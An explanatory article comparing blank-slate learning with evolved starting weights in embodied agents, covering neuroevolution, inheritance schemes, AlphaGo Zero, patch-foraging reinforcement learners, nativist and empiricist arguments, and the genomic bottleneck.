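# Blank-slate learning and evolved starting points in embodied agents

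## What it means for an agent to start blank or with an inheritance

An embodied agent is a program that controls a simulated or real body, so its actions change what it senses next. Most such agents run on a neural network, whose connection weights need starting values. A designer can set these at random and leave the agent to learn every skill in its own lifetime, which makes it a blank-slate (or *tabula rasa*) agent. The starting weights can also come from simulated selection over many earlier generations, which gives the agent an evolved start. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life, evolutionary robotics and machine learning have studied how evolution and learning combine, often in simulated worlds where agents search for food. The question is when an inherited start leaves an agent better off.

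The question of whether an agent starts blank or with an inheritance is a new version of an old dispute about human minds. Nativists hold that some concepts or knowledge are part of a person's initial state, or develop from it without input from the environment. Plato held this view, and Noam Chomsky revived it in the twentieth century by arguing that children could not acquire language as they do without an inborn device for acquiring it. Cain explains in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* that present-day nativists attribute what is innate to natural selection, whereas Descartes attributed it to God.

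Empiricists hold that concepts and knowledge come from experience. John Locke compared the mind at birth to white paper, and radical empiricists allow only general-purpose learning mechanisms that work on sensory input. Empiricism prevailed for so long that philosophers dismissed innateness as a backward idea until Chomsky, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness*.

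Few people now defend either extreme. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a nativist, points out that Chomsky's language acquisition device is itself a device for learning, and that virtually everyone accepts that genes and experience work together. The open question is how much each contributes. In a simulation, unlike with a child, an experimenter can switch off either one and observe the effect.

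### A small neural controller

The networks in this field are often tiny. For a simulated foraging world called MiniWorld, Le (2019), in *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks*, gave each agent three sensors, ten hidden units and three outputs. The sensors read 1 or 0 depending on whether there is food nearby to the left, in front or to the right. Each hidden unit multiplies the three readings by three weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through an S-shaped function. The output units do the same with the ten hidden values, and the largest output decides the move: turn left by 9 degrees, go forward at double speed, or turn right by 9 degrees. In symbols,

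h = f(W₁x + b₁), y = f(W₂h + b₂),

where x is the list of sensor readings, h the hidden values, y the outputs, f the S-shaped function, W₁ and W₂ the tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ constant offsets that some designs leave out. Three on-off sensors allow only eight different readings. As long as the weights stay fixed, then, the agent's entire behaviour amounts to a table with eight rows and one move in each, and the sixty weights determine what the table contains.

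Random initialisation means drawing each weight from a probability distribution unrelated to the task. Le uses a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) draw 321 parameters, each between −1 and 1, for simulated soft robots. A random network still turns every sensor reading into a move, but the moves bear no relation to where the food is. One newborn may turn away from food on its left, while another circles endlessly whenever nothing is in view.

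Lifetime learning changes the weights between birth and death. In reinforcement learning, the agent observes its situation, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (the mapping from observations to actions) to collect more reward over time. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, list maximising a single-number reward as one of the three core tenets of reinforcement learning.

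A reward does not by itself show which weights to change. Backpropagation is the usual way of working that out. It starts from an error at the outputs, goes back through the layers with the chain rule of calculus, and gives for each weight the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η ∂E/∂w,

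where E is the error and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step (0.01 in MiniWorld). The error can have various origins. When de Bruin and colleagues train their robots by reinforcement learning, a second network, the critic, estimates the future reward of an action, and backpropagation shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, describe foragers that learn without any reward. These agents predict what their sensors will read after the next move, and the reading that follows supplies the correct answer.

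### One generation of evolution

An evolutionary algorithm treats the list of weights as a genotype and repeats a cycle of evaluation, selection, recombination and mutation. It needs no error signal or calculus. The first generation has random weights, like a population of blank-slate agents.

During evaluation, each agent lives out its life, which lasts 5,000 time steps in MiniWorld, and receives a fitness score, usually the amount of food it has eaten. In selection, the agents with higher scores become parents. Recombination, or crossover, then combines the weights of two parents to make a child's. In Le's *Evolving Self-supervised Neural Networks* (2019), a second MiniWorld paper, each weight comes from the first parent with probability f₁/(f₁ + f₂) and otherwise from the second, where f₁ and f₂ are the parents' scores. If one parent ate 30 pieces of food and the other 10, the child gets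 about three quarters of its weights from the parent that ate 30. Finally, with a probability of 5 per cent, mutation adds a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05. When there are 20 children, they replace their parents and the cycle repeats, for a hundred generations in all.

In the foraging experiment that Nolfi and Floreano describe, 100 simulated animals live on a grid, each in its own copy of the world. Each of the best 20 becomes the sole parent of five children. Each child inherits a copy of its parent's weights, and mutation alters five of them at random.

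Selection works from very little information. The textbook chapter *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* explains that reinforcement learning uses a reward at every time step (though most may be zero), while an evolutionary algorithm uses only the total at the end, so an agent's whole life is reduced to one number. An agent's sensors deliver readings throughout its life, but Nolfi and Floreano stress that those readings show only very indirectly how well the agent is doing or what it should do differently.

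### Darwinian and Lamarckian inheritance

An agent that learns has the weights it was born with and the weights it ends up with, and the experimenter has to decide which its children receive. Under Darwinian inheritance, they receive the weights the parent was born with, subject to recombination and mutation, while under Lamarckian inheritance they receive weights that include what the parent learned.

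*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) uses a typical Darwinian design. Each of 150 agents trains by reinforcement learning for 1,000 episodes and is then tested on 100 unseen episodes. The best 15 reproduce. Crossover and mutation act on their weights from before training, so their offspring inherit nothing they learned.

That looks wasteful, and for an engineer it may be. De Bruin and colleagues and *Lamarck's Revenge* (Luo, Miras and colleagues, 2023) both study Lamarckian inheritance as a way to get better robots, and a robot builder has no reason to care that mainstream biology rejects it. But Lamarckian inheritance makes it hard to tell what evolution contributed. Suppose a single agent learns for a lifetime and hands its learned weights to a single child, and this repeats for a hundred generations. The last agent will probably forage far better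 than the first without any selection, because it carries a hundred lifetimes of practice. If a Lamarckian population also undergoes selection, the final score combines the effects of selection and inherited practice, and there is no way to separate them from that score alone.

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, object to earlier models that passed learned weights down the generations. Their own method lets each network learn, scores it, and then breeds from the weights it had before learning. Learning can therefore affect later generations only by changing how many offspring an agent leaves. By influencing which genes spread, it can even make learned behaviour inborn over time (the Baldwin effect), but what a newborn starts with still comes from selection rather than from its parents' practice.

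### Three populations

The standard experiment runs three populations in the same world, and comparing each pair addresses a different question. The first population evolves but cannot learn. The second learns but does not evolve, because the experimenter draws new random weights for every agent at the start of each generation. The third both learns and evolves, with Darwinian inheritance.

| Populations compared | What differs | Question |
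|---|---|---|
| Evolution without learning, and evolution with learning | Whether weights change during life | Does learning help an evolving population? |
| Learning from random weights, and evolution with learning | Where the weights at birth come from | Does evolution help a learner? |
| Evolution without learning, and learning from random weights | Both | Which process gets further on its own? |

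The question in the middle row is the one that bears on blank slates, and researchers were slower to ask it. According to Le, the studies that followed Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan's 1987 simulation of the Baldwin effect set out to show that individual learning can assist evolutionary search, which is the question in the top row. Le added the population of random learners to find out whether evolution can also assist individual learning.

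For a fair comparison, the two learning populations must have the same body, sensors, learning rule and length of life, and differ only in their weights at birth. Even then, much more experience has shaped the evolved population's starting weights. If each generation has 20 agents that live 5,000 steps each, a newborn in the hundredth generation has weights shaped by almost ten million time steps of its predecessors' lives, while no earlier experience has shaped a blank-slate newborn's weights. Better performance by the evolved population would therefore show that ancestry helps a newborn within one lifetime of fixed length, but not that evolution reaches that level with less total experience than a blank-slate agent would need if it lived and learned for longer.

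### Why the test is usually foraging

Foraging has been a common task in this work since the early simulations, and *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms* (2025) still describes it as a well-established benchmark for groups of robots. It is attractive partly because fitness is easy to measure. The experimenter counts the items eaten, or in the swarm version the items carried to a drop zone, and can subtract any poison eaten.

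In this task, the agent's actions also determine what it senses later. A network learning to label photographs gets the same photographs however badly it does, but a forager that turns the wrong way may never come within range of food, and so may never sense anything that could teach it what to do about food. Poor behaviour at birth therefore deprives the agent of both meals and the experience that would have improved its behaviour. Even a crude inherited tendency might help in this situation.

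A foraging world also mixes things that stay the same with things that change. A bird species' food may look the same for many generations, which is Nolfi and Floreano's example of a regularity that changes slowly enough for evolution to capture. Learning covers changes that nobody could predict a generation ahead, such as where food is today. The experimenter can adjust the proportions, for instance by keeping the colour of food constant while moving the food about, or by making yesterday's food poisonous.

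### No agent is wholly blank

"Blank" describes an agent's weights, and there is more to an agent than its weights. Marcus writes cognition as a function of four variables,

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would set r and k to zero and reduce a to a bare minimum, such as a rule for adjusting weights in response to reward. That minimum cannot itself be zero. Marcus cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so that the choice of any algorithm already favours some problems over others. A learner's tendency to favour some solutions before it has seen any data is called its inductive bias. The textbook chapter *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?* describes a pure learning system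 as having no bias at all, but the same passage grants that biases exist in any learning system, so the description is best taken as an idealisation.

An agent described as a blank slate can still contain much that its designer put there. The robotics paper *HuMBLE* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to walk with the help of recorded human motion, and compares its method with a policy called "Tabula Rasa" that has no such recordings. A designer still chose this policy's sensors, its set of joint actions, and a reward with terms for following the commanded velocity, survival, and regularisation. The regularisation term is considerably more complex than its counterpart in the main method because, without human examples, it alone has to shape how the robot moves. The reward therefore contains some of the knowledge that the motion data would have supplied.

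Comparing an evolved population with a random one can measure only the effect of what the first inherits and the second draws at random. It cannot measure the effect of anything they share. In MiniWorld, the designer chose the sensors, moves, number of hidden units and learning rate for every agent, so the comparison cannot show how much those choices help. What is inherited also varies between studies. *A Conceptual Bio-Inspired Framework for the Evolution of Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) randomises the weights in every generation so that agents have no innate knowledge of their environment, but lets the layout of the network evolve, so agents still inherit part of their design. De Bruin and colleagues pass on a robot's policy network and give every newborn a random critic.

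In MiniWorld, the signal that guides learning comes from a second set of weights inside the agent, which evolution shapes but learning does not change. In the blank-slate population these weights are random too, so agents begin life with neither skill nor a sensible target to learn towards. They start much worse off than a random network that learns from a reward written by a designer.

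## The case that learning from a blank slate is enough

Researchers who think learning alone is enough have in mind an agent better equipped than MiniWorld's random learners. It has a reward worth pursuing, a general-purpose learning method and a very large amount of experience. They argue that such an agent will discover on its own whatever a designer or evolution might have built in, and that built-in knowledge will eventually hold it back.

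### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, is the best-known statement of this view. It describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first build their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This "always helps in the short term", but in the long run "it plateaus and even inhibits further progress", and the breakthrough comes from a general method that can use more computation. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what people understand about chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

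Sutton argues that building in knowledge takes researchers' time away from general methods and tends to complicate a program so that extra computation helps less. Computation also keeps getting cheaper, so an advantage from built-in knowledge that matters within one research project disappears soon afterwards. He also thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down, even for ideas as basic as space, objects and symmetry. He therefore wants designers to build in only the methods for finding such things, to make "agents that can discover like we can".

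All of Sutton's examples concern knowledge that people put in by hand. The essay does not discuss evolution, and the two general methods it recommends are learning and search. Simulated evolution is a form of search. It needs no human insight into the task, and it can use more computation by running larger populations for more generations. The Bitter Lesson therefore counts against a designer's hints more clearly than against an evolved start. To get from it to a blank slate, one has to add that computation achieves more when a single agent spends it on learning than when a population spends it on selection. (Sutton and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy debated evolution's role in 2025.)

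### Direct fit

Sutton argues from the history of engineering. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) propose how both brains and artificial networks could learn so much without built-in rules. They argue that if a learner has sampled the world densely and widely, almost every new case lies between cases it has already met, so interpolation is enough. This answers the usual objection to empiricism, which is that a learner meets a limited number of examples and so needs inborn rules to cope with endless new cases. In their view, that objection holds only for extrapolation, which means predicting cases outside the range of past experience.

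They illustrate this with a network of about 180,600 adjustable weights, trained on 10,000 points from a sine curve between −5 and 5 and tested on new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions matched the curve inside the training range but were poor outside it, because the network had never learned the rule behind the curve. The researchers then changed the curve so that it followed the sine rule only between −5 and 5 and varied arbitrarily on either side. After training on 30,000 points from the whole range, the same network predicted new points accurately throughout. An agent born with the sine rule would have predicted the whole of the original curve correctly, but would have been wrong over two thirds of the changed one.

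Hasson and colleagues call this kind of learning direct fit and set out five conditions for it. The world must have a stable structure, the learner must sample it densely and widely, and the network must have a great many adjustable weights. The network also needs a suitable objective and regularisation, a pressure towards smoother or simpler solutions that stops it from memorising noise. They think human childhood meets the sampling condition, citing estimates that a child is exposed to several million words a year. They argue that it would be inefficient for evolution to hardwire an ability that a child can learn from the world while growing up.

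They accept, however, that no animal is born blank. They write that evolution tunes the body, the sense organs, the layout of neural circuits and the balance between fixed and plastic connections, and that it can even set connection strengths in advance, as in the retina. But they reject the need for inborn knowledge of particular domains, such as grammar or number. This claim is more modest than "learning is enough", and it leaves evolution a large role in shaping an embodied agent.

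### Games learned from random weights

The first striking demonstrations came from games. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. Two years later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights and random moves and learned Go entirely by playing against itself.

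AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Before each move, a search procedure runs 1,600 simulations guided by the network and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The game's result, z, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

(z − v)² shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, −πᵀ log p shrinks as its move probabilities approach those of the search, and c‖θ‖² penalizes large weights. Improving the network improves the next search, which then produces better training targets for the network.

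After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It rediscovered standard corner sequences from human play and came to prefer variations that nobody had known. DeepMind (2017) said the program was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

Two comparisons test that explanation. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate expert moves. It played better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours, which fits Sutton's pattern of early help and a later plateau. But the imitator never went on to learn from its own games, so this result shows only that self-play beats imitation. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of search as the self-taught player,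 but started from human games and had handcrafted features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11, so a blank start did better than a start with human expertise. The match provides little evidence about evolved weights, since no process had selected Master's starting point for how well it would learn.

AlphaGo Zero still received a good deal from its designers, and Silver and colleagues list the Go knowledge they supplied.

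| Supplied by the designers | Learned from self-play |
|---|---|
| The exact rules, including the legal moves and the scoring | Which moves are promising in a given position |
| A search procedure that uses the rules to look ahead | Who is likely to win from a given position |
| A network shaped to fit the 19 × 19 board | Openings, tactics and endgame play |
| The fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing | |
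| A reward for winning | |

Searching raised the trained network's Elo rating to 5,185, from 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player a 75 per cent chance of winning. Marcus regards supplied parts of this sort as innate structure. The rules would be the most valuable of these parts to a forager. A Go program can use them to work out exactly what position a move leads to, but an animal has to discover what its actions do.

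DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) draws on such results to propose that an agent learning to maximise a reward in a rich enough environment will develop most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. Its main example is a squirrel whose only goal is to minimise its hunger. The squirrel needs perception to identify good nuts, planning to choose where to bury them, memory to find them again, and even some social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where they are.

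### When to leave a patch

Foraging is one way to check such claims against a known best answer. Food often comes in patches, such as berry bushes, that yield less as the forager empties them. A forager that leaves each patch too early spends too much time travelling, while one that stays too long wastes time on a poor patch. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov showed with his marginal value theorem that the best time to leave is when the patch's current rate of yield falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time.

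Suppose a bush gives 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, and every bush is the same.

| Minutes at each bush | Total berries | Berries per minute with a 2-minute walk | Berries per minute with a 6-minute walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 18 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 24 | **4.8** | 2.7 |
| 4 | 28 | 4.7 | **2.8** |
| 5 | 30 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

With a two-minute walk between patches, the forager should leave after three minutes, because a fourth minute would bring 4 berries, less than the 4.8 per minute it can average by moving on. With a six-minute walk, the best average is only 2.8 per minute, so the forager should stay for the fourth minute and leave before the fifth, which would bring only 2 berries. A forager should stay longer in each patch when the patches are further apart.

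The general rule follows from a little calculus. If g(T) is the food gained in T units of time and t is the travel time, the overall rate is R(T) = g(T)/(t + T). At its maximum the derivative is zero, so g′(T)(t + T) = g(T), and therefore

g′(T) = g(T)/(t + T) = R(T).

The left side is the current yield and the right side is the average rate. The theorem defines the best moment to leave a patch but doesn't provide a method for finding it. A blank-slate agent has to learn from its own rewards how quickly patches run down and how long travel between them takes.

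### Foragers that learned the rule

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied whether learners arrive at this behaviour. Their agent moves around a two-dimensional world with two patches and sees a 64 × 64-pixel image of its surroundings. Each step inside a patch earns a reward of

r(n) = 30e^(−0.01n),

where n counts the steps it has spent there. Steps outside earn nothing. The patch darkens as its yield falls, and the distance between patches is 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares, depending on the map. With these values, the best stay works out at about 24 steps on the map with the shortest journey and about 40 on the map with the longest.

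They compared three learning algorithms. DreamerV2 learns a world model, a network that predicts the observations and rewards that follow the agent's actions, and improves its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps. In effect, it learns an approximate version of the rules that AlphaGo Zero's designers supplied. PPO and R2D2 are model-free: they adjust behaviour from experience without learning to predict the world. The researchers trained each algorithm in three runs of 1.5 million steps, then tested the best policies 25 times on each map.

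DreamerV2 scored higher than PPO on every map. On at least three of the four, the theorem's optimal stay was within a quartile of DreamerV2's median, and the agent mostly erred by staying too long, as many animals do. For PPO, the optimum fell outside the middle half of the results, and the agent stayed longest on the map where the optimal stay was shortest. R2D2 showed no sign of learning, so the researchers left it out of the tests.

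Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, rather than reward maximisation alone, produces efficient patch leaving. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because they tuned none of the algorithms and one of the two model-free ones failed altogether. An earlier experiment also shows that model-free agents can learn the task. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained twelve such agents in a three-dimensional world with two patches 5 to 12 metres apart. The agents learned to stay in a patch 9.6 steps longer for every extra metre between patches.

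On average, these agents stayed 15.8 steps longer than the optimum given by the theorem, because their algorithm discounts future rewards, so food in the present patch counts for more than the same food after a journey. When Wispinski and colleagues calculated the optimal stay with discounting, the average excess fell to 0.9 steps, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The model-free agents trained for 120 million steps, eighty times as many as DreamerV2. The worlds, sensors and algorithms differ too much for that ratio to be a precise comparison, but the two results are consistent if a world model reduces the experience a blank-slate forager needs and is not essential for learning the rule. Both experiments also tested agents in conditions close to those they had trained in. Fonseca and colleagues tested on the four training maps, and Wispinski and colleagues trained with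 patches 5 to 12 metres apart and tested at 6 to 12. The agents were interpolating, which is where direct fit should work, and the results don't show how they would cope with patches twice as far apart.

Blank-slate learners can also discover foraging behaviour that earlier designers built into their models. Many flocking models reward agents for matching their neighbours' velocity, so flocking is part of the objective. The foragers in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026) learn independently, cannot see their targets, share no information and interact only through vision. They learn to gather in groups even though they are not directly rewarded for grouping.

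### How much experience the learner gets

All these learners had far more practice than an animal could get. A person who played ten games of Go a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, and AlphaGo Zero played 27 times as many in three days. A model-free patch forager took 120 million steps, equal to 24,000 MiniWorld lifetimes and twelve times the combined experience of all the agents in MiniWorld's hundred generations. Steps in different simulators are not equivalent, but the amount of experience seems closer to a lineage's than to an individual's.

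Sutton replies that this matters less each year for an artificial agent, because computation gets cheaper and a program can practise for as long as its owner can pay. For animals, Hasson and colleagues argue that people underestimate how much information a lifetime contains, since an animal sees each object from thousands of angles and gets feedback on every movement. An agent with a world model can also learn more from each real step, because it can practise inside the model.

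None of this helps an agent that must act well immediately. In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a new-born gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. They also don't guarantee how quickly a reinforcement learner will learn. But they argue that agents need less inborn knowledge as lives get longer and environments richer, because no agent has room for everything that might be useful in both the Arctic and Africa. The patch-foraging experiments cannot test the gazelle's problem, because an agent could not die from foraging badly. Each episode ran for its full 1,500 or 3,600 steps however little the agent collected, and then another began. A forager that can starve could die during its early period of random behaviour, and the scores don't account for that risk.

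### Who supplies the reward

The designers also chose the foragers' goal. Both patch-foraging teams rewarded the agents for every step inside a patch and made the patch's colour show its current yield. Wispinski and colleagues defend the colour cue because, they argue, animals often have such information, for instance when they can see how many apples are left on a tree. The reward is harder to reconcile with a blank slate, because it makes food worth seeking before learning begins.

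Empiricists reply that a very simple reward can lead to complex behaviour. AlphaGo Zero received one number at the end of each game, which showed whether it had won but not how to play Go. Silver and colleagues add that the exact choice of reward may not matter much. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or minimised its pain would need much the same perception, movement and memory as one that minimised its hunger. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to their paper, argues that several abilities call for more than one reward, but agrees that a single number is sufficient for acquiring knowledge and for learning. Hasson and colleagues also point out that a network can learn a great deal by prediction, as Nolfi and Floreano's foragers do.

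However, an agent that predicts perfectly where berries grow still needs a reason to go there. Hunger, pain and survival are similar as rewards because all are closely tied to staying alive, so the similarity does not extend to every possible reward. Hasson and colleagues write that only a small set of objectives will produce adaptive behaviour, and a randomly chosen objective is unlikely to be one of them. Unlike an artificial forager, an animal has no designer to give it an objective, so the empiricist case needs another account of where its goals come from.

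## The case that inherited structure is needed

Nativists attribute an animal's goals, and much of its skill, to natural selection. Animals that found food rewarding left more offspring than those that did not, so hunger became innate. Nativists draw their arguments from the design of artificial learners, the abilities of young animals and the size of the genome. A group at Indiana University has raised newborn chicks and artificial agents in matching surroundings, which is the most direct test so far.

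### Hidden structure in artificial learners

Marcus holds that systems described as blank typically have parts supplied by their designers, as AlphaGo Zero did. He argues that almost every neural network contains innate structure, including its number of layers and the order of its training examples, although researchers seldom discuss such choices as claims about what should be innate.

Marcus argues that such structure matters by comparing DeepMind's Go programs with its earlier Atari player, which had neither the rules of its games nor a tree search. He thinks the Atari system could not have reached the top level at Go without changes. If he is right, the Go programs owe part of their strength to what their designers added. He has no experiment to support his claim, only a suspicion that DeepMind tried the unaltered system on Go, failed and did not report the failure.

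Convolution is a better-documented example. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so once it has learned a pattern in one corner, it can recognise it in the others. Yann LeCun, who is best known for this work, wrote in 1989 that good performance on real-world problems requires some built-in knowledge of the task. By 2017 his view had changed considerably. When Marcus proposed ten candidates for innate machinery in a public debate, including representations of objects, causality, paths and obstacles, and a capacity for cost-benefit analysis, LeCun replied that none of them needed to be innate.

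The evidence from foraging agents favours LeCun on cost-benefit analysis. The patch foragers that Wispinski and colleagues trained from random weights learned to weigh the food in front of them against travelling to the next patch, but no mistake could kill them. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which may do better with a small set of inborn skills than with a flexible brain that has to learn from life-threatening falls.

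Some empiricists reply that evolution is a kind of learning over a longer period. Marcus objects that this defines learning so broadly that it covers everything Locke, Plato and Chomsky had in mind, which leaves the debate unsettled. He describes evolution as a way of building machinery that contains prior knowledge. His distinction between evolution and learning is more useful for deciding what a newborn agent should start with, because a newborn already has the results of evolution but hasn't yet learned anything.

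Marcus admits that his positive case is weaker than his criticism, since nobody had searched systematically for innate knowledge that helps across many kinds of problem. His AI examples have the same limitation as Sutton's. People designed the built-in structure in all of them, so the examples show that a good starting point can help a learner, but not that evolution is a good way to find one.

### Competence soon after birth

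In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) uses evidence from animals to argue that inherited structure is needed. He begins with a system that used more than ten million labelled examples to learn to answer questions about images. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect as many answers. Children therefore cannot depend mainly on labelled examples, and many researchers conclude that children must have a powerful way to learn from raw sensory input.

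Zador accepts that such a method may exist, but thinks many animals have too little time to use it. They function well within twelve days of birth, some within about 28 hours or sooner. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. His example of a squirrel that can jump between trees within months is less convincing, because the squirrel has plenty of time to practice.

Experiments with deer mice separate inheritance from upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so they cannot have learned the design from their foster mothers.

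Zador still gives learning a role, describing inherited structure as a scaffold on which rapid learning can build. In rats, for example, certain brain cells become active only in particular places and together form a map. The map appears when pups first explore outside the nest, so the tendency to form one is inborn, but its contents depend on where the pup goes.

He also explains why selection should favour early competence. Suppose two species reach the same adult ability, but one has 98 per cent of it at birth while the other has 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. More of the first species will live long enough to breed. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put this into a simple model. If p(t) is the probability that an animal is still alive at time t, and c(t) is how well it performs, then

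p(t + 1) = p(t)[1 − α(1 − c(t))],

where α sets how dangerous poor performance is. Take a time step of one day and an α of 0.1. An animal that performs at 98 per cent from birth has a 94 per cent chance of surviving its first thirty days. One that starts at 50 per cent and improves steadily to 98 per cent has a chance of about 45 per cent, although by the end of the month it is just as capable. In the researchers' simulation, animals with high inborn ability replaced those born blank within several dozen generations.

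However, the model includes no penalty for inborn skill and no changes in the world. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot explain why mammals remain helpless for so long after birth.

### The size of the genome

If newborn animals owe their competence to the way their brains are wired, the genome has to carry the information for that wiring. Zador shows that it cannot do so by listing the connections. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, and each is one of four types, which takes two bits to record. Its capacity is therefore about

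2 × 3 × 10⁹ = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

or three quarters of a gigabyte. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the neuron at the far end of one connection means picking one out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. The full list would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador calls this at least six orders of magnitude, a slight overstatement.) The true gap must be larger, because the genome also has to build the rest of the body.

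Other estimates differ in detail. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit for each connection and still finds a large shortfall. Shuvaev and colleagues consider both the cortex alone and the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons have nearly the same wiring in every member of an inbred strain.

| Nervous system | Genome capacity in bits | Bits needed to list the connections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
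| *C. elegans* (Shuvaev and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁴ | About 2,000 times more room than needed |
| Human cortex (Shuvaev and colleagues) | About 10⁹ | At least 10¹⁵ | Too small by five to six orders of magnitude |
| Human brain, one bit per connection (*Lost in translation*) | 6 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ | Too small by a factor of about 17,000 |
| Human brain, naming each target (Zador) | 6 × 10⁹ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | Too small by a factor of about 600,000 |

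The genome's shortfall alone could equally support the empiricist view that experience must supply whatever the genome leaves out. *Lost in translation* argues from it that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be identical from one person to the next. Zador combines the shortfall with evidence from young animals to reach a nativist conclusion. These animals are competent before they have had time to learn, and the genome cannot list their neural connections, so he argues that it must contain compact rules for generating those connections. For example, the single rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size.

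Zador calls the limit on how much wiring a genome can specify the genomic bottleneck, and suspects that it is useful. A rule short enough to fit in the genome has to leave out accidental detail, which makes it more likely to work in new situations. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than forty times as large as the human one, so evolution could have given humans a larger genome.

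The bottleneck does not apply to most simulated foragers. A MiniWorld agent's genotype lists each of its sixty weights, so the agent is in the same position as the worm. Selection can produce any sixty numbers that work in that world, whether or not they follow a general rule.

### Compressing a trained network

Shuvaev and colleagues in Zador's group have since used two networks to test whether a short set of rules can encode a complicated skill. The larger p-network (p for phenotype) does the task. The smaller g-network represents the genome and produces the p-network's weights. Every neuron in the p-network has a binary label. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair builds the whole p-network.

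The researchers looked for a g-network G that makes

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

small. E₀ is the p-network's error before it has had any training of its own, H is the complexity of the genome (in practice, its number of weights), and γ sets the balance between them. They trained a p-network briefly, adjusted the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights, used it to build a new p-network, and then repeated the cycle, 500 times for the simplest task.

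| Task | Compression | Correct at "birth" | Correct after full ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights would score about 10 per cent on either task. In the first row, 1,973 parameters generated a network with 636,010 parameters. When the researchers shuffled the weights of a digit network, its initial score fell to chance, so the skill depended on which neurons the g-network had connected, not only on the range of the weights.

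The method also worked for agents. In the video game BeamRider, initial performance remained excellent with up to about 3,500-fold compression. A simulated cheetah whose network had been compressed 4.9-fold ran well from its first episode. Cheetahs that started from random weights often learned to tumble forwards or slide along on their backs, whereas those with compressed networks ran conventionally. After the researchers raised gravity by 50 per cent, both groups did badly at first, but the cheetahs with compressed networks recovered much faster, apparently because they had no odd habits to unlearn.

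Other results gave less support to the idea that a bottleneck extracts general knowledge. A network initialised with the ability to read digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random network. A network initialised with the ability to sort photographs started ahead of a random one but did not improve any faster. Shuvaev and colleagues distinguish this head start from faster learning, and their experiments provide much better evidence for the head start.

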